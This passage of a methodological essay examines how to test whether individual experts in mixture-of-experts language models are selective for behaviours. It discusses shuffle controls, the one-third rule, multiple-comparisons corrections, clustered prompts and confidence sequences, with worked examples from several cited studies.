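An expert can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Expert B rescues 0.20 logits on location prompts, only a third as much as expert A. If B rescued just 0.02 logits on every other kind of prompt, it would still be highly selective for locations.

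The opposite case occurs in real models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports what happens to Mixtral without expert 3 of layer 1, the one expert there that creates enormous hidden-state values. The last column below counts only the part of each score above what guessing would earn:

| Test | Intact | Expert removed | Relative fall | Fall in score above chance |
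| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths, written answers) | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58% | 58% |
| MMLU (knowledge, four options) | 67.8 | 42.5 | 37% | 59% |
| ARC-Challenge (science, four options) | 56.6 | 36.0 | 36% | 65% |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 82.5 | 73.1 | 11% | 29% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 85.0 | 75.7 | 11% | 27% |

Random removal changed the average over all nine tests by 0.02 percent, so this expert matters far more than most, but it matters for every test. An experimenter who looked only at GSM8K and BoolQ would see a side effect one fifth the size of the main effect, and might wrongly conclude that the expert is specific to maths. Accounting for guessing removes much of the contrast between mathematical reasoning, which the paper singles out as especially affected, and the other tests. The reliability of a selectivity result depends on which other behaviours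 are tested, and their scores have to be comparable.

### Patching in the same expert's vector from another prompt

Lu and colleagues' content-shuffle test asks something narrower: does the effect of L44E069, their Qwen3 candidate, depend on what its patch vector contains? The test has three steps:

1. Compute the expert's patch vector for each of the 128 validation prompts.
2. Reassign the vectors among the prompts by a fixed shuffle, so that the vector for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" might go to a prompt about someone's native language.
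3. Add each borrowed vector to the corrupted run of its new prompt, and measure the rescue of that prompt's own answer.

Lu and colleagues measured a rescue of 0.463 logits with the matching vectors and −0.032 with the shuffled ones. The difference was 0.491 (0.256 to 0.753) when they averaged first within each relation, or type of fact, and then across relations.

The shuffle reuses the same vectors, so both conditions have the same vector lengths, expert and prompt position. Anything the vectors all share, such as a general boost to confident answers, would still produce a rescue after the shuffle. The shuffled rescue is about zero, so no shared component explains the effect.

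The test does not show that L44E069 is the only expert whose vectors carry information about the fact. A co-active expert might also pass, with a smaller effect, and Lu and colleagues do not report the shuffle for any other expert. The test also does not measure selectivity. An expert that helps with facts, grammar and arithmetic alike, by writing a vector suited to each prompt, would pass because its vectors would not help when moved to the wrong prompt.

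It is also unclear how specific the vector's content is. The most common relation supplies only 12 of the 128 prompts, so a random shuffle will pair two prompts of the same relation less than about one time in 20. Most shuffled vectors therefore come from unrelated prompts, and a vector from a prompt about a native language is unlikely to favour Virginia over Milan. A stricter test would shuffle vectors only between prompts of the same relation. If a vector from another prompt about an American road still favoured Virginia, its content would be closer to "somewhere in America" than to the fact itself.

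Lu and colleagues' breakdown by relation comes closer to a selectivity test. L44E069 rescued between 0.83 and 1.39 logits on five relations whose answers are places: citizenship, country, administrative location, headquarters and place of work. It rescued 0.02 logits on musical or literary genre and 0.04 on an athlete's position. The five place relations make up 31 of the 128 prompts but account for about 56 percent of the total rescue. The name "factual-recall expert" may therefore be too broad, and "place expert" may be a better guess.

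This is only a guess. Each relation has just five to twelve prompts, and "continent", which also has places as answers, has a rescue of only 0.29. The pattern comes from the validation results, so testing it requires new prompts. All of these prompts test factual recall, so they cannot show what the expert does in other tasks.

### The one-third rule

Salomone and colleagues set a numerical standard for selectivity. The on-target effect is the effect on the claimed behaviour, and the worst off-target effect is the largest effect on any other behaviour in the comparison. Their rule requires the second to be at most one third of the first. They apply it in two forms:

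point rule: worst off-target effect ≤ on-target effect / 3

interval rule: upper limit of the worst off-target effect < lower limit of the on-target effect / 3

Suppose patching expert A rescues 0.60 logits on locations (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.70), and its largest off-target effect is 0.12 logits on dates (0.06 to 0.18). A passes the point rule because 0.12 is below 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. It fails the interval rule because the upper limit for dates, 0.18, is above a third of the lower limit for locations, 0.50 / 3 = 0.167.

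The interval rule is stricter than a 95 percent interval suggests, because it assumes that both estimates are wrong in the unfavourable direction at once. An alternative is to put one interval around the margin, on-target / 3 minus off-target. For A the margin is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. If the two sets of prompts are independent, its half-width is

√((0.10 / 3)² + 0.06²) = 0.069

The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15, so A passes this version narrowly. It would also pass the strict version with about 36 percent more prompts of each kind, provided the averages stayed the same. The same results for one expert thus give two passes and a fail depending on the rule, so the experimenter has to choose the rule before seeing the data. The choice of one third is a convention and isn't based on any property of the models.

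A small off-target effect can also result from how rarely the router selects A, rather than from what A computes. Suppose the router selects A on every location prompt but on only one date prompt in five. An average effect of 0.12 over all date prompts is then 0.60 over those where A is active, the same as for locations. A's output is therefore just as useful for dates when the router selects it.

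Ternovtsii and Bilak report a result that may be of this kind. When they replaced the output vector of the expert they had labelled geographic, the probability of geographic words fell by 45.8 percent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. The router may never have selected the expert on the control prompts, in which case the control shows only which prompts use the expert and nothing about its content.

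The whole layer can also be selective. Patching it rescues 1.00 logits on locations. If patching it rescued only 0.20 on dates, A would account for 60 percent of the layer's rescue on both, and the selectivity for locations would be a property of the whole layer. A selectivity table should therefore list, for each behaviour, how often the expert was active and how much patching the whole layer rescued.

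### The Command A+ experiment

Salomone and colleagues applied the rule to Command A+, which has 32 layers of 128 experts and runs eight of them, plus one shared expert, on each token. They recorded where the router sent tokens from labelled texts. For each of three languages and three skills, they then selected the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how disproportionately an expert is used on that kind of text. Before removing any experts, they registered these six families and the behaviour they expected each to support.

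They then masked one family at a time and measured the rise in next-token loss on every behaviour. To pass, a family had to satisfy the one-third rule, and its on-target effect had to exceed a random null (the mean plus two standard deviations from about ten random sets of 16 experts). The table gives the main results in nats. The language results use Wikipedia articles that were not used to choose the families.

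| Family | On-target effect | Random null | Worst off-target effect | Point rule | Interval rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
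| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | fail by 0.009 | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | not given | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passes the interval rule. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, and the worst side effect of the removal was less than a quarter of the main effect. The general-reasoning family fails the first test, because removing random sets does as much damage.

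Three families pass the point rule, but that count is unreliable. Spanish passes by 0.002 nats and code fails by 0.009, while the intervals around their on-target effects are more than 0.1 wide. Verdicts this close to the threshold are better reported as undecided. The main run used a version of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits. When Salomone and colleagues repeated it at 16-bit precision, Arabic's result was almost the same (1.81), but Spanish went from passing by 0.002 to failing by 0.015.

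Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its distinctive script and vocabulary make it easy for a router to separate. Chinese also has a distinctive script, but its family falls far short of passing, so script can't be the whole explanation. They accept that one surviving family cannot show why Arabic is special.

### A verdict that changes with the corpus or the metric

The Spanish family passed comfortably on the first set of texts, from the translation benchmark FLoRes-200. On Wikipedia text, removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, right at the limit. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, numbers 30 and 86. Removing only the 14 unshared Spanish experts would show whether the two shared experts cause the damage, but the study does not include this run.

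Another reason to doubt that the Spanish experts do work for Arabic is that removing them raises the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, while removing 16 random experts can raise it by as much as 0.64. Under the one-third rule, the whole 0.43 counts against the Spanish family. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to delete the family without hurting Arabic, but a claim about what the experts do should use only the off-target damage beyond what removing comparable experts causes. For a single expert, this means also measuring how much removing co-active experts damages the other behaviours.

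For mathematics, the result depended on the metric. Measured by loss on the reference solutions, the off-target effect was 22 percent of the on-target effect, which satisfies the point rule. Measured by accuracy, it was 69 percent, since removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a set of maths problems and by 11 on a general test. Salomone and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning that maths and general questions share, which a model uses when it solves a problem but hardly uses when it is scored on a given answer.

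That is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. The maths set had 25 problems, so 16 points is four problems, and the study used one run. Chance could easily move the ratio to either side of one third. The language-model loss for code is a more precise measure, but the off-target share it gives depends on the choice of text, at about 35 percent on solutions and 48 percent on the problem statements.

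Researchers should repeat the test of a single expert at least once with a second source of text and once with a second measure. If the results disagree, they should state the conditions under which the claim holds, for example "selective on encyclopedia text, by loss".

### How good was the test itself?

Each random set has the same number of experts as the family it is compared with, but the sets apparently weren't matched on how much the model uses them. Part of the gap between 1.80 and 0.64 could therefore come from the family's removal taking out more of the active computation. A fairer null would draw random sets that receive the same total routing on Arabic text as the family does.

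Ten draws also give a rough threshold. If the effects of random sets are normally distributed, an eleventh random set would exceed the estimated mean plus two standard deviations about 4 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent if the true mean and standard deviation were known. The Arabic result is nearly three times the threshold, so this difference doesn't put it in doubt. For a family like Chinese, with an effect of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.42, a few hundred draws would be more reassuring.

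The study has no negative control, a case in which the right answer is known to be "not selective". One could treat each random set as a family, assign it the language it harms most, and count how often these sets pass the one-third rule. If they often passed, Arabic's pass would be weaker evidence of selectivity.

The positive control covers only part of the method. In Qwen3, Salomone and colleagues found that the top experts for two languages overlap much more (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those for a language and a task (0.19), as earlier work had reported. This confirms that separate groups of experts can be detected from the routing records. They don't report removing any experts in Qwen3, so the control does not show that a selective group there could be identified by masking and the one-third rule.

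Finally, the worst off-target effect covers only the same domain, and the rule compares Arabic with other languages and maths with other skills. The verdict does not depend on whether removing the Arabic family damages arithmetic, so the result shows only that the family is selective among the languages tested.

### Some behaviours are easier to move than others

Athmaram and colleagues measured many interventions against many behaviours at once. For nine concepts, they promoted the path of experts that each concept's words most often use in Qwen3, and recorded how the odds of every concept's words changed relative to a random path. These are the values they report in the text, in log-odds, with the corresponding change in the odds:

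| Path promoted | Effect on religion words | Effect on the path's own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | +2.59 (13 times) | +2.59 (13 times) |
| Money | not given | +1.16 (3.2 times) |
| Law | +0.70 (2.0 times) | +0.55 (1.7 times) |
| Nature | +1.67 (5.3 times) | −0.40 (0.7 times) |

Promoting the nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. Someone who had measured only religion words would have found a large effect, well above that of a random path, and could have mistaken the nature experts for religion experts. Athmaram and colleagues found that overlap between paths does not predict this leakage, so shared experts do not seem to explain it.

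One possible explanation is that religion words are easy to raise. Each row of the grid shows how one intervention affects different behaviours, which tests selectivity. Each column shows whether other interventions also move the same behaviour. Religion passes both tests, because its path affects religion words most and no other path raises them as much. Law fails the row test, because its path does not affect law words most.

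The grid tests paths of 16 experts forced in at more than twice their natural weight, so its results are weak evidence about any one expert. But the same layout would suit single experts well. If the rows are the candidate and its co-active experts, and the columns are five or six behaviours, readers can judge both specificity and selectivity from one table.

### From families to single experts

Researchers testing a single expert can use the Command A+ study's procedure directly, by naming the behaviour and its competitors in advance, judging by the worst off-target effect, and using intervals. The study's results don't carry over to single experts, partly because the families it masked are much larger than they sound. Salomone and colleagues identify experts by number and mask those numbers at every layer. Experts in different layers that share a number are otherwise unrelated networks,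 so a family appears to contain 16 × 32 = 512 experts.

A family may fail even though it contains a selective expert, or pass because of many contributions too small to detect individually. Dividing 1.80 nats by 512 doesn't give the effect of removing a typical member, because the effects of removing experts don't add up. Engmann and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers of OLMoE they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. When single-expert effects are that small, the ratio of off-target to on-target effects is mostly noise, and an expert will usually fail the interval rule because there are too few prompts.

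A clear failure may have a more interesting cause. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the individual neurons whose outputs add up to an expert's output, in six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, and kept the top 6.25 percent in each layer for each kind of text, such as maths, medicine, code or Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent.

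The specialised neurons cluster in certain experts. In Qwen3, 16 percent of experts had an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to one kind of text, and together they held 83 percent of such neurons. These experts also hold neurons that matter for other kinds of text, and removing an expert takes out both. The expert could therefore fail the one-third rule even though part of it is highly selective.

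Zhou and colleagues rank neurons mainly by the size of their contributions, but a large contribution can have little effect on a behaviour. Their results suggest a follow-up for an expert that has a real effect but fails on selectivity. Experimenters could remove only the neurons inside it that score high for the claimed behaviour, remove the same number of its other neurons as a control, and apply the same rule to both.

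## Correcting for many layers, experts and related prompts

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the expert had no effect. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, an expert that has no effect passes one time in 20. Testing all 6,144 experts in Qwen3 would therefore give about 307 passes on average even if none had an effect. The real number would be somewhat lower, because experts that the router never selects cannot pass.

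Much shorter lists cause the same problem. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average. The salmon study that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* its name was subtitled "an argument for multiple comparisons correction".

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A family is the set of tests that one correction covers. The three common corrections start from the p-values of the whole family.

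The **Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 6,144 experts the threshold is 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, so an expert's average effect has to be at least about 4.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, at or below 5 percent, regardless of how the tests are correlated.

**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and accepts results until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

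**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The experimenter finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values.

Here are six invented experts:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
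| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0.0083, accept | 0.0083, accept | 0.0083, accept |
| 0.009 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0100, accept | 0.0167, accept |
| 0.026 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0125, reject | 0.0250, accept |
| 0.031 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0167, reject | 0.0333, accept |
| 0.045 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0250, reject | 0.0417, reject |
| 0.400 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0500, reject | 0.0500, reject |

Five experts pass without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. The third expert's 0.026 is just above its own limit, but Benjamini–Hochberg accepts it because the fourth expert passes. Papers often report this as an adjusted p-value, or q-value, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) defines for M tests as

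q_(i) = the smallest value of p_(j) · M / j over all j ≥ i

For the third expert, the candidates include 0.026 × 6/3 = 0.052 and 0.031 × 6/4 = 0.0465, so q is 0.0465.

The false discovery rate is the share of false positives averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, so the share in one particular list can be higher. If none of the 6,144 experts matters, for example, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 percent produces an empty list about 95 percent of the time and a list made up entirely of false positives the rest of the time. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which screens hundreds of components extracted from a model's activity, therefore overstates the guarantee when it suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

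The choice of correction matters most for borderline results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 interventions (three methods in each of six models), and 14 remain significant. Working back from the q-values gives raw p-values of about 0.012 and 0.018 for the two weakest of the 14. Neither would have been significant under Bonferroni or Holm.

### The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give

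Lu and colleagues get their p-values from a sign-flip test. If an expert has no effect, its measured effect on any prompt is as likely to be positive as negative (this assumes that the errors are symmetric around zero). The experimenter therefore flips the sign of each prompt's effect at random, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times:

p = (flipped averages at least as extreme as the real one + 1) / (repetitions + 1)

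With 10,000 repetitions, p cannot fall below about 10⁻⁴, however strong the effect, so no expert could pass the Bonferroni threshold for 6,144 tests. Reaching that threshold takes about 123,000 repetitions (6,144 / 0.05 = 122,880), and with that number an expert passes only if no flipped average matches the real one. Several times as many repetitions would give a more stable answer.

The number of prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. With n prompts there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the two-sided minimum is 2/2ⁿ. With five prompts the minimum is 0.0625, and passing the threshold for 6,144 experts takes at least 18 prompts.

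### The maximum statistic

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated. Tests of co-active experts often are, because they use the same prompts, and when the corruption weakens the behaviour more on a prompt, there is more for every expert to restore.

The permutation maximum statistic corrects for testing many experts. In each repetition, the experimenter randomly keeps or flips the sign of each prompt's effects, for all experts together, and records only the largest average effect among the experts. An expert passes if its real average exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. If some experts have noisier effects than others, the experimenter should first divide each average by its standard error.

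Suppose expert A rescues 3, 2, 2 and 1 logits on four prompts and expert B rescues 2, 3, 1 and 2, so both average 2. Of the 16 sign patterns, only the one with no flips gives either expert an average of 2, so the maximum statistic gives each a one-sided p-value of 1/16 = 0.0625, corrected for testing both. Bonferroni would give 0.125, double each expert's uncorrected p-value of 0.0625. If B's effects were instead 2, 3, −1 and −2, B would average 2 when the last two signs were flipped. Two of the 16 patterns would then count, and the maximum statistic would give A a p-value of 0.125, the same as Bonferroni.

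The gain over Bonferroni is usually small. For eight experts with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the one-sided threshold falls from 2.50 to 2.38 standard errors. The gain disappears if the experimenter tests specificity instead of rescue, because the specificities of a fixed set of co-active experts add up to zero and are therefore negatively correlated. In a large scan, the more useful property is that 10,000 repetitions are enough even for 6,144 experts, because the experimenter compares each expert with the 95th percentile of the maxima instead of comparing its p-value with 8.1 × 10⁻⁶.

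| Situation | Suitable correction |
| --- | --- |
| Making a shortlist that will face a new test on fresh prompts | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Testing a few experts or claims named in advance | Holm |
| Crediting individual experts directly from a scan on shared prompts | maximum statistic |
| Widening confidence intervals, or checking a published list quickly | Bonferroni |

Benjamini–Hochberg is a poor basis for concluding that any one expert causes a behaviour, because it allows some false positives by design. Its standard guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated.

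### When one hypothesis needs no correction

An experimenter who fixes one expert, layer, measure and comparison before examining fresh prompts runs one test, with a significance cut-off of 0.05. This holds whether the search covered 15 experts or 6,144, because the errors in the new measurements did not influence the choice.

Lu and colleagues report p = 0.0012 for the specificity of L44E069 in Qwen3, after accounting for related prompts. This is strong evidence as the result of one planned test on validation prompts, but a scan of 6,144 experts with no effect would produce about seven p-values this low by chance.

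For L19E006 in Mixtral, specificity is below zero, with a corresponding p-value of 0.031. If the two models are treated as a family of two tests, this result is not significant with Bonferroni, because 0.031 is above 0.025. It is significant with Holm, because the other model's p-value of 0.0012 is tested first and passes, which leaves a limit of 0.05 for Mixtral. Testing each model at 0.05 is also defensible, since Lu and colleagues present them as separate case studies.

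Registering hypotheses in advance limits how many are tested, but testing more than one still raises the chance of a false positive. Before they saw any ablation results, Salomone and colleagues registered six expert families and set their one-third ratio and random null from separate control runs. A random set of experts has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding that null, so the chance that at least one of six would do so is about 22 percent. If only one family had passed, and only barely, the result would have needed a correction.

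The number of tests also grows with every choice the experimenter leaves open on the validation data. Three outcome measures, two subsets of prompts (all, or only those on which the expert is active) and three matched controls give 18 possible tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 60 percent. Because they share prompts, the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. Trying a neighbouring layer after the planned one fails raises it further.

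These 18 tests need a correction if passing any one of them would count as support for the claim. Each test can stay at 0.05 if the claim requires the expert to pass all of them, because a false claim would then have to pass every test. For the same reason, a candidate is less likely to pass by luck if it must beat both its average co-active expert and its closest match in routing weight.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly groups tests into families "by their claims, not by convenience." The 16 tests behind its main claims form one family, of which seven are significant before Holm correction and six after. The paper also warns that a non-significant result after correction does not show that the effect is zero. Correction makes false positives rarer but also makes real effects easier to miss.

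### An audit with 60 tests

The audit by Engmann and colleagues shows how much can depend on the definition of a family. They wanted to know whether routing statistics predict which experts matter, and tested four statistics that pruning methods use:

- how often the router selects the expert (utilization rate);
- the size of the expert's activations (activation norm);
- the expert's average routing weight when active;
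- how much its activations vary (activation standard deviation).

They tested each of the four statistics at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), giving 60 combinations, or cells. In each cell, they compared how much the loss rose when they removed the highest-ranked active expert and when they removed the lowest-ranked one, at 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. If the statistic is informative, removing the highest-ranked expert should tend to raise the loss more.

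They measured effect size with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and ran two significance tests. The t-test is based on the average difference, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, so a few extreme tokens have less influence on it. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each model. They treated any cell in which the two tests disagreed as noise, and no cell passed.

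A null result could mean that the method is too insensitive. As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the procedure with the experts ranked by their actual routing weight at that token. This gave five tests per model, so the threshold was 0.05/5 = 0.01. One cell, the last layer of OLMoE, passed with d = +0.231. They take this as evidence that the method can detect a signal. They claim only that none of the four statistics produces a reliably positive effect at the token level, not that the true effects are exactly zero.

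The contrast with the control relies on treating two very similar results differently:

| | Qwen1.5-MoE, layer 23 | OLMoE, layer 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking of the experts | activation standard deviation | routing weight at the token |
| Cohen's d | +0.222 (0.08 to 0.36) | +0.231 (0.09 to 0.37) |
| t-test p-value | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
| Corrected threshold | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Wilcoxon p-value | 0.036 | 0.019 |
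| Verdict | noise | signal |

The Qwen and OLMoE cells both pass the corrected threshold on the t-test. Engmann and colleagues count the OLMoE result as a signal but reject the Qwen result as noise because of its Wilcoxon p-value. They do not state a cut-off for the Wilcoxon test, and only one between 0.019 and 0.036 would separate the two results. Both would count as signals at a cut-off of 0.05, and both would count as noise at the corrected threshold.

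One consistent correction does produce both verdicts. If all 60 cells form one family, which fits the claim about all three models, the threshold is 0.00083 and the Qwen cell fails on the t-test alone. If the 15 control cells form another family, the threshold is 0.0033 and the OLMoE cell passes. But the verdicts then differ because the families differ in size, not because of the effects, which differ by 0.009 with a standard error of about 0.1.

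The other cells do not look entirely like noise either. Six of the 60 have a t-test p-value below 0.05, and d is positive in all six. Chance alone would produce about three cells below 0.05, only one or two of them with positive d. If the cells were independent, six or more cells with both a positive d and a p-value below 0.05 would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. Across all 60 cells, d is positive in 44, including 14 of the 15 for activation norm, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent. The average d for activation norm is 0.065, not far below the 0.079 for the control.

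These counts are post hoc, and the cells are not independent because several statistics describe the same experts. The counts give reason to suspect a small real effect, but they do not prove one. One successful control cell also does not rule out low sensitivity. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 0.0025, the t-test would detect a true d of 0.1 only about one time in 20.

The contrast between the four statistics and the control is therefore weaker than Engmann and colleagues suggest in the paper. In the abstract on the conference website, they make it look stronger still by putting all 60 effects below 0.17, which overlooks the 0.222. The contrast is clearer within OLMoE's last layer, where the four statistics have effects between −0.095 and 0.051. The practical advice also still applies. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.065 would mean that the higher-ranked expert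 matters more on about 53 percent of tokens, which is little help in choosing a candidate.

### A rule without a known error rate

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn used a different kind of safeguard in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. They asked a model the same question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and looked for experts with higher routing weights in the languages where it answered correctly. The rule has several steps:

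1. Leave out the first and last layers (six at each end in Qwen3), which mostly handle the language itself.
2. Leave out the roughly 5 percent of experts that have very high weights on many questions.
3. Subtract each expert's average weight in that language.
4. Keep an expert if a one-tailed Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gives p ≤ 0.05 for the right answers against the wrong ones.
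5. Require the medians of the two groups to differ by at least 0.005 in Qwen3, or 0.01 in GLM-4.5-Air.
6. If more than 25 experts remain, keep the 25 with the best combined rank on the test statistic and the size of the difference.

After the exclusions, Qwen3 has about 4,400 candidates, so the significance test alone could let through about 220 by chance for every question. Bandarkar and colleagues give this risk as the reason for the magnitude threshold. A footnote on the ranking cites Benjamini and Hochberg, but ranking is only the first step of their procedure. It does not control the false discovery rate unless each ranked p-value is then compared with its limit.

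The magnitude threshold probably removes many false positives, but the share is unknown. The threshold is the same for 12 languages as for 42, although medians over 12 vary more by chance. The cap limits false positives to 25 per question, but it doesn't limit the proportion of selected experts that are false positives. On the questions with 42 languages, the rule selected an average of 24.0 experts in GLM-4.5-Air, so the cap probably applied to most of those questions.

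No expert could pass a Bonferroni correction with this test, because the threshold would be around 10⁻⁵ and the p-value cannot be that small. With 12 languages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001, which occurs when the model is right in six languages and wrong in the other six.

Removing the chosen experts together did far more harm than removing random experts or those chosen for another question, which is evidence that the rule works for the set as a whole. It doesn't give an error rate for individual experts, because the result could be the same if only five of about 20 contributed to the effect. A claim that any one of them causes the behaviour therefore needs a separate test.

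### Prompts that share a relation or template

Another weakness of the p-values in the language experiment is that the test treats the languages as independent, but a model probably routes a question similarly in Spanish and Portuguese. Prompts that share a template or a relation (type of fact) cause the same problem. Six prompts of the form "X is located in" have similar wording and the same kind of answer, so an expert that helps with one will probably help with the others. The six prompts are better evidence about that relation than one prompt would be, but they add little evidence about factual recall in general.

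A rough formula gives the loss of information. If n prompts fall into equal groups of m, and the effects within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent prompts. Lu and colleagues' 128 Mixtral prompts cover 26 relations, about five each. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 59.

Lu and colleagues deal with this by averaging within each relation first and then resampling the relations instead of the prompts. An invented example with ten prompts shows the difference, assuming for simplicity that all prompts of a relation have the same specificity:

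| Relation | Prompts | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 6 | 1.0 |
| Native language | 2 | 0.4 |
| Genre | 1 | 0.0 |
| Athlete's position | 1 | −0.2 |

The average over prompts is 0.66, and flipping the signs of individual prompts gives p = 0.008. The average over relations is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.0 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.30, and flipping the signs of whole relations gives p = 0.5. The evidence looks stronger in the prompt-level analysis because that analysis counts the country relation six times.

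To get a 95 percent confidence interval, the experimenter draws four relations at random with replacement, averages their means, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the averages. With only four relations, this interval would be unreliable, and a sign-flip test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. Adding more relations helps with this, but adding more prompts per relation does not.

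In real data, counting each prompt separately can make the p-value far too small. Counted that way, L44E069's specificity of 0.400 is about six standard errors from zero, with a p-value of around one in a billion. Resampling whole relations raises the p-value to 0.0012. For the negative specificity of L19E006 in Mixtral, it rises from about 0.001 to 0.031. Both results remain significant, but the Mixtral result only narrowly.

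The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the experimenter claims only that an expert helps to recall countries, the units are the individual country prompts, and the test needs no other relations. Averaging by relation also changes the quantity being measured, since a relation with one prompt then counts as much as a relation with 12. The experimenter should decide which average the claim concerns before seeing both.

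### Checking the results before the experiment is finished

Because interventions on large models are slow, researchers may check the results after every 100 prompts and stop once they are significant. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks at a threshold of p < 0.05, an expert with no effect appears significant about 14 percent of the time, and with ten checks about 19 percent. Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals have the same problem, because their coverage is guaranteed only for a sample size fixed in advance.

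*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences for such experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, with at least a 95 percent probability that all of them contain the true value. The experimenter can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason without losing that guarantee.

The simplest version divides the permitted 5 percent error among all possible looks. For scores between 0 and 1, look n gets an error allowance of

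δ_n = 6 · 0.05 / (π² n²)

These allowances add up to 0.05 over all n. The interval at look n is the average so far plus or minus √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n). After 1,000 prompts, being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the interval's width, to ±0.095 from the ±0.043 of the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed at 1,000.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For every possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m on each new score. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching a capital of 20. The interval at any time contains the values of m against which the capital is still below 20. Wrong values drop out quickly when the scores vary little. Asiaee measured how much of a grammatical behaviour several sets of attention heads restored in GPT-2 Small. After 2,000 prompts, the betting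 intervals were about ±0.005 and the simple ones ±0.070. Betting needed 102 prompts to show that a set of 13 heads restored at least 90 percent of the behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875.

Asiaee tested the intervals in 500 runs per setting, including runs that checked after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Coverage stayed at or above the stated level for both versions.

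For single experts, the main difficulty is that scores must lie within fixed limits. Asiaee expresses rescue as a share of what the corruption removed and clips it to between 0 and 1. But if an expert's effects are only noise around zero, this clipping makes their average positive, because negative values become zero. Clipping to between −1 and 1 avoids this, and the method allows that range after rescaling.

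The effects are also much smaller than those of the GPT-2 circuits. L44E069's specificity is about 7 percent of the logits that the corruption removed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simple version would need more than 9,000 prompts to distinguish that from zero. Betting would probably need far fewer, but for a test of a few hundred prompts, it is easier to fix the number of prompts in advance and analyse the results once.

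Confidence sequences account for repeated looks at the data but not for a search over experts. An experimenter who scans K experts can correct for the search by giving each one an error allowance of 0.05/K, as Asiaee suggests. For the simple version, this widens the interval only modestly, because the width depends on the logarithm of the allowance. With 6,144 experts and 2,000 prompts, the interval widens from ±0.070 to ±0.084.

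## Fixing the minimum effect and the sample size in advance

A small p-value, even after correction for the number of experts searched, shows only that an expert's effect is probably not zero, not that it is large enough to support the claim. Every expert that the router selects adds something to the hidden state, so its true effect on a logit difference will rarely be exactly zero, and a test with enough prompts will detect even a small effect.

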